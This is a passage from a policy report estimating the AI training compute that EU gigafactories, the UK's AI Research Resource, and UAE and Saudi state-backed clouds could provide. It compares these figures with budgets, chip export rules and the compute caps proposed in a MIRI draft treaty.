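Open Future, a European think tank, doubts that European customers will need computing on this scale. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies become major customers of a gigafactory and exempts the services they sell there from some of the tender's sovereignty rules. Open Future argues that the sites may therefore depend on the same American companies whose dominance they are supposed to reduce. More fundamentally, it objects that building a few enormous sites before the demand exists would steer European companies and researchers towards the one kind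 of AI development that such sites suit.

The Commission argues in the tender that public purchases reduce investors' risk and that big cloud companies can keep the sites viable in the early years. Bidders must show that they already have interested customers and explain how and by when they will bring in more European ones. The Commission also describes the response to its informal 2025 call as robust.

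Those 77 proposals came from organisations that wanted to build gigafactories, so they are weak evidence of demand from users. The chip shortage of 2026 is better evidence. If rents stayed near $3 per H100-hour, a working site should easily find customers, though many might be foreign. Prices in 2028 are much harder to predict.

Full occupancy can make it harder for a state to train its own model, because an operator that has leased most of its chips to cloud companies for several years may be unable to free tens of thousands at once. A half-empty site could provide a large block of chips more easily, but it might also go bankrupt.

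### A tenth of a large gigafactory

Suppose one team gets a tenth of a 100,000-chip site for the 90 days of a standard run. If the site really is as fast as 100,000 H100s, the team can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP (10,000 chips × 7.78 million seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip), slightly less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

However, EuroHPC's H100-equivalent rates new chips higher than the one used for the standard run does. Its index combines memory speed with arithmetic speed in formats from 4-bit to 32-bit. The H100 cannot do 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so newer chips score far above it on that part of the index, even though large training runs mostly use longer formats. A B200 counts as 3.2 H100s on the index but has 2.25 times the H100's 16-bit speed.

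| Chips on the site | Number needed to count as 100,000 | H100-equivalents in 16-bit | FLOP from a tenth in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| B200 | 31,250 | 70,300 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| GB300 | 22,000 | 55,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

With any of these chips, the team would pass 10^25 FLOP but stay well short of 10^26. Reaching 10^26 in 90 days would take about a third of a site full of H100s, or nearly 60% of a site full of GB300s.

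### What one site's first-phase money would buy

The second example starts from the public money for a medium site.

1. The EU's €100 million and the member states' €100 million come to about $227 million, at the rate implied by Shelton's figures.
2. At $3 an hour, this buys 76 million H100-hours.
3. Each hour provides 1.44 × 10^18 useful FLOP, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

In total, the first-phase money for one site would just cover a final training run at 10^26 FLOP, but the payments span five years. Spread evenly, they would pay for about 1,700 H100s running constantly, or 7% of the site's minimum size. If half of that computing time went to ready-made services at the same price, the rest would provide about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough for one run at 10^25 FLOP.

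The public authorities could try to take the hours in a single block. Even if the operator agreed, a site with 25,000 H100-equivalents would need 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and could serve no other users during that time.

The real price may differ from $3. EuroHPC is buying software and support along with the chips, which adds to the cost, but it expects a large discount for its long commitment. The five-year contracts discussed earlier cost between $0.90 and $1.80 per H100-equivalent hour. At those prices the same money would buy two to three times as much compute.

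### What the EU could train

JUPITER, with 24,000 H100-equivalents, is the largest cluster in the public fleet. Reserving all of it for 90 days would allow a run of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 75 times what a Grand Challenge winner's two million hours could provide. EuroHPC's allocations therefore limit European model developers much more than its hardware does. A government-backed team could train at 10^24 FLOP today with an award no larger than those of 2024, and at 10^25 FLOP with half of JUPITER for 24 days.

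The EU has no single annual budget for AI computing, so the closest figure to compare with these runs is the first-phase funding for gigafactories, including the member states' half. That funding comes to about $45 million a year for a medium site and $453 million a year for all seven sites.

| Run (FLOP) | Final run at $3 an hour | Share of one medium site's yearly money | Share of all seven sites' yearly money |
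|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $2.1 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10^25 | $21 million | 46% | 5% |
| 10^26 | $208 million | 460% | 46% |

With the usual fourfold allowance, a whole programme at 10^25 would take 18% of the annual funding for all seven sites. One at 10^26 would take almost two years' funding, and the participating states would have to agree to spend it on a single model. None of this money will pay for computing until the first gigafactory opens. Until then, a European run at 10^26 on public machines would take all of JUPITER for four months.

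## The UK's AI Research Resource

The United Kingdom gives researchers and small companies free time on its public AI supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap that MIRI proposes, in a little over five days. A startup backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can get enough time on it for a run slightly above that cap. A run at 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole machine for 17 months. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, but much of the new money will buy chips for running finished models rather than training them.

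### The machines

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025 with two supercomputers. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200 chips, the same type JUPITER uses. It cost £225 million, according to *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* by BriCS, the University of Bristol centre that runs it. Dawn, at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel Max 1550 chips. Each has about 85% of an H100's 16-bit peak speed, so Dawn is equivalent to about 870 H100s.

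The resource did not grow in its first nine months. *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister's written answer to Parliament on 27 April (Narayan, 2026), gave the same chip counts for April 2026 as for July 2025.

An upgrade was already under way at Cambridge. In January the government had announced £36 million for AMD's MI355X chips, which would increase capacity there sixfold by spring 2026, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful as government backs* (2026). The new machine, Zenith, officially launched in June. By then the Alan Turing Institute was using it to improve a sea-ice forecasting model, the University of Cambridge reports. But the university's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* dates the start of early access to August, so the upgrade was a few months late.

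The guide describes eight chips per server but does not give the number of servers. Reaching six times Dawn's 16-bit speed would take about 2,100 MI355X chips. At that number, £36 million would be about £17,000 per chip, including servers and network, or about half the installed H100 price used earlier in this report. Zenith also gets money from a second research programme, which may explain part of the gap. The sixfold figure may also refer to a shorter number format, in which the AMD chips have a larger advantage.

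### The money and the contracts

Narayan told Parliament that the government would invest up to £2 billion in public computing until 2030. Of this, about £1 billion is for the AIRR expansion and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. A pound is worth about $1.34 at the rate in Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026).

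In June 2026 the government announced another £750 million machine, separate from Edinburgh's. It is part of the AIRR and will combine several kinds of chip. *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to possible host sites, explains how the budget is divided.

| Part of the new AIRR machine | Budget | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of chip for running models | £150 million | Contracts worth £146.8 million announced in December 2026 |
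| Further specialised chips | £250 million | A later tender, for the second phase |
| Chips from established makers, data centre and related costs | £350 million | DSIT asked possible hosts to come forward by 10 August |

The first phase should open in early 2028 and the second in the financial year 2029–30. DSIT had planned to award the £150 million in summer 2026. The three winners, announced on 6 December, are the British companies Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). With Zenith, these contracts total about £183 million, or 18% of the £1 billion.

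The choice of chips is partly industrial policy. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) argues that a few large companies dominate the market for AI chips, but that demand is moving towards specialised designs, where British firms could compete. The government wants to be an early customer for these chips. They could still help with reinforcement learning, because a model spends much of that stage generating attempts, but they would be far less useful for pre-training.

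Edinburgh's machine will probably have more chips that can train models. The city's supercomputing centre, EPCC (2026), expects to announce the winning bidder in early 2027 and open the service in the first quarter of 2028. The centre's new computer room will supply 24 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 H100s, which could perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. However, the government intends the machine for high-precision modelling and simulation, such as climate research. Users of its predecessor, ARCHER2, will already be waiting for it, because ARCHER2 is closing more than a year before the new machine arrives.

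### Who gets how much

The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes the smaller access routes. The larger awards come through research calls and the Sovereign AI fund. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) describes a pilot scheme that pays for time on commercial clouds. The last column below gives the training compute each maximum award could provide at the standard speed.

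| Route | Who it is for | Largest award | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users | 10,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 GPU-hours | 2.9 × 10^22 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams | 150,000 GPU-hours | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Cloud pilot (closed July 2026) | About 20 small and medium-sized companies | £400,000 of credit | 2.6 × 10^23 at $3 an hour |
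| Sovereign AI | Selected startups | 1 million GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Scientific projects in priority fields | 1.4 million GPU-hours | 2.0 × 10^24 |

Even a Gateway grant could support a single training run above 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which MIRI's draft treaty requires advance approval. The run would reach that threshold after about 6,900 of the grant's 10,000 hours.

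The open access call has the highest limit, but few teams could reach it. According to the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), the call has about 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for five awards of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum size (50,000 hours). Applicants review each other's proposals, and officials sort them into three tiers. The top tier has priority, and a partial lottery can decide between proposals within a tier. Winners get usage quotas over the life of the project, which could prevent a team from using thousands of chips at once. The call also favours fields such as fusion, materials and medical research, so a general language model would fit better under the Sovereign AI fund.

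### One startup's million hours

The UK government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund buys shares in British AI companies and can also give startups time on the AIRR. Of the first seven companies it supported, Callosum received an investment and the other six received computing time. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* sets the maximum at 1 million GPU-hours per startup, worth about $3 million at the standard price.

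1. One GPU-hour on Isambard-AI provides 1.44 × 10^18 useful FLOP, so a million provide 1.44 × 10^24.
2. A run at 10^24 FLOP takes 694,000 of those hours.
3. The startup has 306,000 hours left for experiments and failed runs.

That margin is thin. If total compute is 2.2 times final-run compute, the middle ratio from Cottier and colleagues, a startup with no other chips could do a final run of only 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is close to what Sarvam used to pre-train its 105B model, although Sarvam's reported award was almost 18 times as large. To train right at the cap, a British startup would need to copy a proven design and get it working quickly.

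Demand for computing time far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI can provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year if every chip runs constantly, so granting every request would have used its full capacity for about 17 months. The fund responded by doubling the total computing time available to its startups.

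### The whole machine, and twenty times as much

A standard run on all of Isambard-AI would perform:

5,448 chips × 7.78 million seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's 10^25 threshold but less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

Isambard-AI and Dawn together are equivalent to about 6,300 H100s. Twenty times that is 126,000, which could perform 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or complete a 10^26 run in 23 days, if they were all on one network. However, the government did not specify a number format in its promise, and the published plans for the new AIRR machine suggest much less training capacity.

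| Assumption | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI today | 5,448 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Twentyfold growth, measured in 16-bit | 126,000 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| GB300 chips use all 30 megawatts planned for the new machine | 36,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| The £350 million for established chips and the data centre all buys H100s | 10,900 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

The last row is the most realistic guide to training, since the other £400 million is for specialised chips. Its figure is too high because some of the £350 million must pay for the building, but it may be too low because chips sold in 2028 should deliver more computation per pound than an H100 does now. Even so, the promised twentyfold growth is more than ten times the figure in the last row, and Edinburgh's machine would not close that gap. The government could still meet its target by counting 4-bit or 8-bit speeds on chips that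 run finished models, but this would do little for a national training run.

### Many small projects or one large model

A 90-day run on all of Isambard-AI would use 11.8 million GPU-hours, enough to give almost 12 startups or nearly 1,200 Gateway users their maximum allocations. The government created the AIRR because British researchers and small companies could not get enough AI chips, and spreading the hours serves that purpose best. Dawn alone has supported more than 350 projects. Astronomical AI used Isambard-AI to develop tools for diagnosing lung cancer, and Prima Mente is building models of biological data to study Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. A single national language model would replace few of these projects and would be weaker than the leading commercial models.

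The argument for a large national model is that it gives a country control over its AI. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, cites an American export order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from all customers worldwide in June 2026. British firms that had started building on them lost access overnight, though Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Hazell writes that a country renting its AI from abroad leaves someone else holding "the off switch". The danger is real, but Hazell works for BriCS and so has an interest in arguing for public computing.

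Training a model from scratch is only one way to avoid losing access to AI if the US government restricts it. A British bank could download an open model such as gpt-oss-120B and keep using it on its own servers whatever the US government decided. A British-trained model makes more sense where customers need to know exactly what it was trained on, or where it can learn from data that foreign developers don't have.

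Cosine, one of the fund's first companies, is testing that market with a coding model called Lumen Sovereign, due in late 2026. Its partners include BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems. Hazell does not say whether Cosine is training the model from scratch. If a startup adapted an existing model instead, MIRI's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training would let it use only 7% of a million-hour award.

At 10^25 FLOP, the two uses of the machine conflict less than they seem to. A training run of that size would take all of Isambard-AI for 53 days, or 15% of its hours in a year, leaving the rest for other users. The government has reserved the right to pause open access projects for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", so it could clear at least part of the machine at short notice. At 10^26 FLOP, training one model would shut out all other users for well over a year.

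### What the UK could train

Isambard-AI could perform the largest single training run, at 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. In the same period, Dawn could perform 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and Zenith up to 1.6 × 10^25 if its sixfold increase over Dawn holds in 16-bit arithmetic. Dawn and Zenith are in Cambridge, so an ordinary training run could not combine them with Isambard-AI.

The largest single allocation is through the open access call, which offers up to 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP per project. The Sovereign AI fund offers up to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP per startup. Actual awards may be smaller.

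Spread evenly over five years, the £1 billion for expansion comes to £200 million a year. The table compares that sum with the standard price of renting chips for the final run.

| Run (FLOP) | Time on all of Isambard-AI | Maximum startup awards needed | Final run at $3 an hour | Share of one year's £200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 days | 0.7 | £1.6 million | 0.8% |
| 10^25 | 53 days | 7 | £16 million | 8% |
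| 10^26 | 17 months | 69 | £156 million | 78% |

A programme at 10^25 FLOP, with the usual fourfold allowance, would cost 31% of a year's expansion funding, and one at 10^26 would cost more than three years' worth. A government that wanted a 10^26 model before 2028 would have to rent most of the chips, because neither of the new £750 million machines will be open by then.

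## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia announce larger sums for AI than almost any other state, but they spend much of the money on shares in foreign companies or on data centres for American tenants. The largest well-documented model from either country took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the EU's threshold. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which has about 4,000 Nvidia chips, would take almost 11 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The United States has approved enough chips for one state-backed company in each country to reach that total in about a month once the chips are installed.

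### What the $148 billion includes

The UAE's investment in AI, at home and abroad, is widely reported to be $148 billion. Only some of that buys computing power that the state can direct. At the standard price, the full amount would pay for 71 final runs at 10^27 FLOP.

MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment company, owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. In February 2025 the UAE agreed to invest €30 billion to €50 billion in an AI campus in France, which is at least a fifth of the $148 billion. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds from the region were discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, so more investment may follow. Owning shares in OpenAI gives an investor a claim on its profits but no right to use its chips.

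Some of the foreign investment helps secure access to chips. When the US Commerce Department loosened its export rules for the UAE in July, its export control bureau noted that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure (BIS, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* likewise announces both a new cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in the company's American sites. If "matching" means dollar for dollar, each dollar the UAE spends on computing at home adds two dollars to the headline total.

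### Stargate UAE and the five-gigawatt campus

In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents launched a project to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42 as leader of the consortium that will build it. G42 is an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.

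The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026)). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reports that G42 was discussing the other four gigawatts with large American cloud companies. Most of the campus is therefore meant for American tenants, and the Emirati state would have to negotiate with them for computing time there.

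The first 200 megawatts are late. The head of the state investor Mubadala promised them for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). At the end of October, G42 still expected them to start in 2026 but gave no date. In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a paid newswire article, described the phase as "supposed to be live this year". It reported plans for roughly 100,000 GB300 chips but not how many had arrived.

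The article also puts the investment at up to $10 billion for the full gigawatt, which is far too low. At the building costs quoted earlier, $43 million to $57 million per megawatt over five years, a gigawatt would cost $43 billion to $57 billion. Ten billion dollars would pay for about the first 200 megawatts.

War has since put the single campus in doubt. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and mapped it beside an air base that American aircraft use. According to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), planners now want a network of smaller sites, some underground and ringed with air defences. Reuters relied on six unnamed sources and could not establish whether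 the government had approved the new plan.

Smaller sites would hardly affect a run at 10^26 FLOP. Finishing one in 90 days takes about 12,900 GB300s, which draw about 27 megawatts. Finishing a 10^27 run in the same time takes ten times the power, about 270 megawatts at one site. On a 200-megawatt site, it would take almost four months instead of three.

A 10^26 run would use about 58 gigawatt-hours, or 0.03% of the UAE's consumption in 2025, so electricity is not an obstacle either. Running the whole campus all year would strain the grid. IT Business Net calculates that Stargate's full gigawatt could use 10.3 terawatt-hours annually, while the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast about 6 terawatt-hours for all the country's data centres in 2030.

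Microsoft has given the clearest account of chips already in the UAE. In November 2025 it reported having the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there and licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. Measured by 16-bit computing speed, that is about 6,700 H100s installed and another 18,800 licensed. Microsoft uses its chips there to sell cloud services, including access to American models.

A smaller local company, Aleria, deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips in 2026, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). The deployment includes a data centre in the United States, so the number in Abu Dhabi may be much lower.

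### The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud

The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, a separate system, is the computing power that the government can most clearly direct. CNAS lists it as operational, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement sponsors it for public bodies and regulated industries such as banking. Oracle operates it, partly on G42's infrastructure.

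Dividing the budget by the number of chips gives about $885,000 each, nine times what the same computing power would cost at the price used earlier for installed H100s. The budget must cover much more than the cluster. It equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi set aside for its entire government digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, including office software, automation and staff training. At the earlier price, the chips and their servers would cost about $386 million, or 11% of the total.

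A standard run on the whole cluster, counting each chip as a B200, would go as follows:

1. The 4,000 chips are equivalent to 9,000 H100s.
2. At the standard speed, those perform 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.
3. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 321 days.

The government bought the cloud to run its administration with AI. Training a national model would require the same chips, so the government would have to move its own services off them first.

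### HUMAIN's plans and its working chips

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns HUMAIN, the company that carries out most of the kingdom's AI plans. HUMAIN plans to spend over $100 billion and aims to build 2,200 megawatts of capacity. That is about $45 million per megawatt, within the range of building costs given above. The $100 billion is therefore best read as the cost of reaching the target, not as money HUMAIN has on hand to train models.

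The target varies between announcements. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* gives 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 by 2034. It also describes HUMAIN's current working cloud, which is built on Nvidia's B300 chips and should grow to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, or 1.6% of 2,200 megawatts.

| Measure of HUMAIN's Nvidia supply | Chips |
|---|---|
| Planned for Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years | up to 600,000 |
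| Approved for export in November 2025 | up to 35,000 |
| First batch | 18,000 |
| Room in the cloud by mid-2027, at 480 chips per megawatt | about 16,800 |

The plan for 600,000 chips comes from HUMAIN (2025), which did not say how many would be in each country. RCR Wireless News' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* describes the first batch and two 100-megawatt sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, that HUMAIN planned to open in early 2026. The last two rows of the table are so similar that they may describe the same chips. If they do, the whole first batch will not be working until more than a year after the original date. HUMAIN has also signed a $10 billion deal with AMD, whose chips are not in the table.

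Much of the planned capacity is already committed to specific companies. In November 2025, HUMAIN agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI and a 2,000-megawatt cluster for Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models. Together, the two projects exceed the 2,200-megawatt target. Amazon Web Services plans to install up to 150,000 AI chips in a zone that HUMAIN is developing in Riyadh. In October 2026, HUMAIN added 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity, of which 50 will go to an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

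HUMAIN reports that customers use over 90% of its existing cloud, so a large training run on it would displace paying customers. One of the first customers is the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses the cloud to detect fraud and support inspections.

Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia spends AI money on foreign shares. HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. At the standard price, the same sum would have rented enough chips for a training run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

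### The American conditions on the chips

The Commerce Department approved exports to both companies in November 2025. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Reuters, in a report carried by the radio station KFGO, valued 35,000 of the chips at about $1 billion.

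The announcement did not detail the requirements. Two months later, a policy brief from the Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), raised the idea of making them public. The requirements could in principle include a limit on what the companies may train, though the announcement mentions only security and reporting.

For the UAE, a public rule replaced most of this arrangement in July 2026. Under Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), several groups can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

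- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI

The rule limits who may have the chips, but not how many they may have or how large a training run may be. State-owned companies and contractors of government agencies are not covered automatically, so an Emirati research institute that wanted its own cluster might have to apply. The Commerce Department promises to decide such requests within 30 days.

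G42's exemption is also temporary and expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department extends it. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 must apply for approval if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. If they did become U.S. companies, the UAE might find it easier to import chips through them but harder to decide how the chips are used.

American rules still restrict what everyone can use the chips for and which customers they can serve. In guidance from May 2025, BIS warned that exporters may need a licence if they know a Chinese company will use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The November 2026 rule goes further, as Morrison Foerster explains, and requires a licence for chips in any data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Under these rules, a Gulf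 state could still train an Arabic model of any size for its own use.

Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group of countries that the UAE joined in July (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*), so it has no exemption like the UAE's and HUMAIN still needs licences. HUMAIN wants 600,000 chips, and 35,000 is only 6% of that.

American politics could change the terms for either country. Freifeld quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who objected that chips might reach China and that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. But a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule ended debate inside the administration over each licence. The UAE could be sure of its access only until the rule changed, so a state planning a large training run would have good reason to get the chips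 first.

### Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

Both countries have trained language models from scratch, and the developers have released enough detail to estimate the compute they used. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2. The Saudi Data and AI Authority started ALLaM, and HUMAIN later took it over.

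The table applies the usual formula to figures from the developers' technical reports and model pages. All five models use every parameter for each token.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| K2-65B | 2024 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| ALLaM 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 |
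| Falcon-H1 34B | 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 |

Training Falcon 180B took more compute than training DeepSeek-V3 did a year later, though Falcon was much weaker. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon, for about seven million chip-hours. The UAE could therefore train a model in 2023 with almost four times the compute that MIRI's proposed cap would allow, without owning a large cluster.

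Emirati training runs have barely grown since Falcon 180B. K2-V2 took only a third more compute than Falcon, while Meta had already used ten times Falcon's compute for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Limited access to chips is part of the reason. The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to the Gulf in 2023, and G42 received approval for 35,000 GB300s in November 2025, only weeks before K2-V2 came out and too late for the model to have used them. Because Abu Dhabi trained these models with limited supplies, they are little evidence of what it will do with the new chips.

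Building on an existing model takes less compute than training one from scratch, and developers in both countries have done it. In the UAE, MBZUAI built the first version of K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model, on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Saudi researchers built some versions of ALLaM on Meta's Llama 2. HUMAIN planned to use Nvidia's Nemotron, a set of open models and training tools, to help develop its chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

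HUMAIN Chat launched on a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM. If that version was trained on as many tokens as the 7-billion-parameter one, its training took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just over MIRI's cap.

A cap at 10^24 would therefore restrict the UAE more than India or most European developers. Under MIRI's draft, MBZUAI could keep using K2-V2, but its next model would have to use at most a fifth of K2-V2's training compute.

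### What the chips would allow

The next table shows a standard run on the computing power available to the states, assuming they can direct G42 and HUMAIN. Each GB300 or B300 counts as 2.5 H100s.

| Chips the state can direct | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, operational | 9,000 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 321 days |
| UAE: G42's 35,000 approved chips | 87,500 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 33 days |
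| Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN's cloud in mid-2027 | 42,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 69 days |
| Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN's 35,000 approved chips | 87,500 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 33 days |

Only the first row describes a system that was working in 2026 and has a published chip count. The approvals are limits on what the two companies may buy, and the chips might be spread across several sites. G42 could also put its share into Stargate, where OpenAI and Oracle would be the main users.

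Adding the chips of foreign companies makes the totals much larger.

| All chips in the country | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| UAE: the Abu Dhabi cloud and Microsoft's chips of 2025 | 15,700 | 4.9 × 10^25 |
| UAE: the same, plus Microsoft's later licences and Stargate's first phase | 285,000 | 8.9 × 10^26 |
| Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN's cloud in mid-2027 and the 84-megawatt expansion | 143,000 | 4.4 × 10^26 |

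These totals are theoretical maximums. The Saudi row may count some capacity twice, because the 34 megawatts of the expansion that are not for the American customer may be the same as HUMAIN's own 35 megawatts. The row also includes the whole expansion, on the assumption that all of it is in Saudi Arabia. The UAE's second row depends almost entirely on Stargate, whose first phase alone could reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

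In 2025 Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the chip agreement reserved a fifth of the UAE's imports for G42 and left the rest to American companies. Under a similar split, the Emirati share of Stargate's first phase would be 20,000 GB300s, which could supply 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 19 months.

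### What the two states could train

The Abu Dhabi cloud is the largest fleet that the UAE demonstrably controls, and it could perform 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a standard run. HUMAIN has not published the current size of its cloud, so the best figure for Saudi Arabia is the 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP planned for mid-2027.

Finished models are the best guide to the most compute a single project can get, because CNAS found no detailed access rules for the Abu Dhabi cloud and HUMAIN sells its computing time commercially. Training the UAE's K2-V2 took the equivalent of 3.5 million H100-hours at standard speed, 3.5 times the most that Britain's Sovereign AI fund offers a startup. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM 7B took about 150,000 H100-hours, and the 34-billion-parameter version took perhaps 740,000.

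Budget shares are rougher here than for India or the UK because neither country publishes a yearly budget for AI computing that matches these projects. For the UAE, the table uses $1.18 billion, a third of Abu Dhabi's three-year digital strategy, which is public money for all kinds of digital services. For Saudi Arabia, it uses $20 billion, a fifth of the company HUMAIN's planned $100 billion, much of which HUMAIN would probably borrow.

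| Run (FLOP) | Final run at $3 an hour | Share of Abu Dhabi's yearly digital budget | Share of HUMAIN's plan, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $2.1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10^25 | $21 million | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 10^26 | $208 million | 18% | 1% |
| 10^27 | $2.1 billion | 177% | 10% |

A programme at 10^26 FLOP would cost $833 million with the usual fourfold allowance. That is 71% of one year of Abu Dhabi's digital budget, but less than a third of what HUMAIN paid for its shares in xAI.

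Both states can afford a 10^26 training run. The UAE could complete one by devoting the Abu Dhabi cloud to it for most of a year, or much sooner on G42's approved chips. Saudi Arabia probably won't have a large enough cluster at home until 2027, unless HUMAIN takes over capacity meant for tenants. Both could also rent chips abroad, as the Technology Innovation Institute did for Falcon 180B, if they found an owner willing to lease a large enough cluster. They would still need engineers who can run tens of thousands of chips together, which no Emirati or Saudi team has yet shown it can do.

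At 10^27 FLOP, the UAE and Saudi Arabia can no longer decide on their own whether to train a model. The UAE would need either most of Stargate's first phase, which would require the agreement of OpenAI and Oracle, or almost 11 months on all of G42's approved chips. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN would take just as long on its approved chips, and would need licences for about 94,000 more to finish in 90 days.

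## South Korea, Japan and Switzerland

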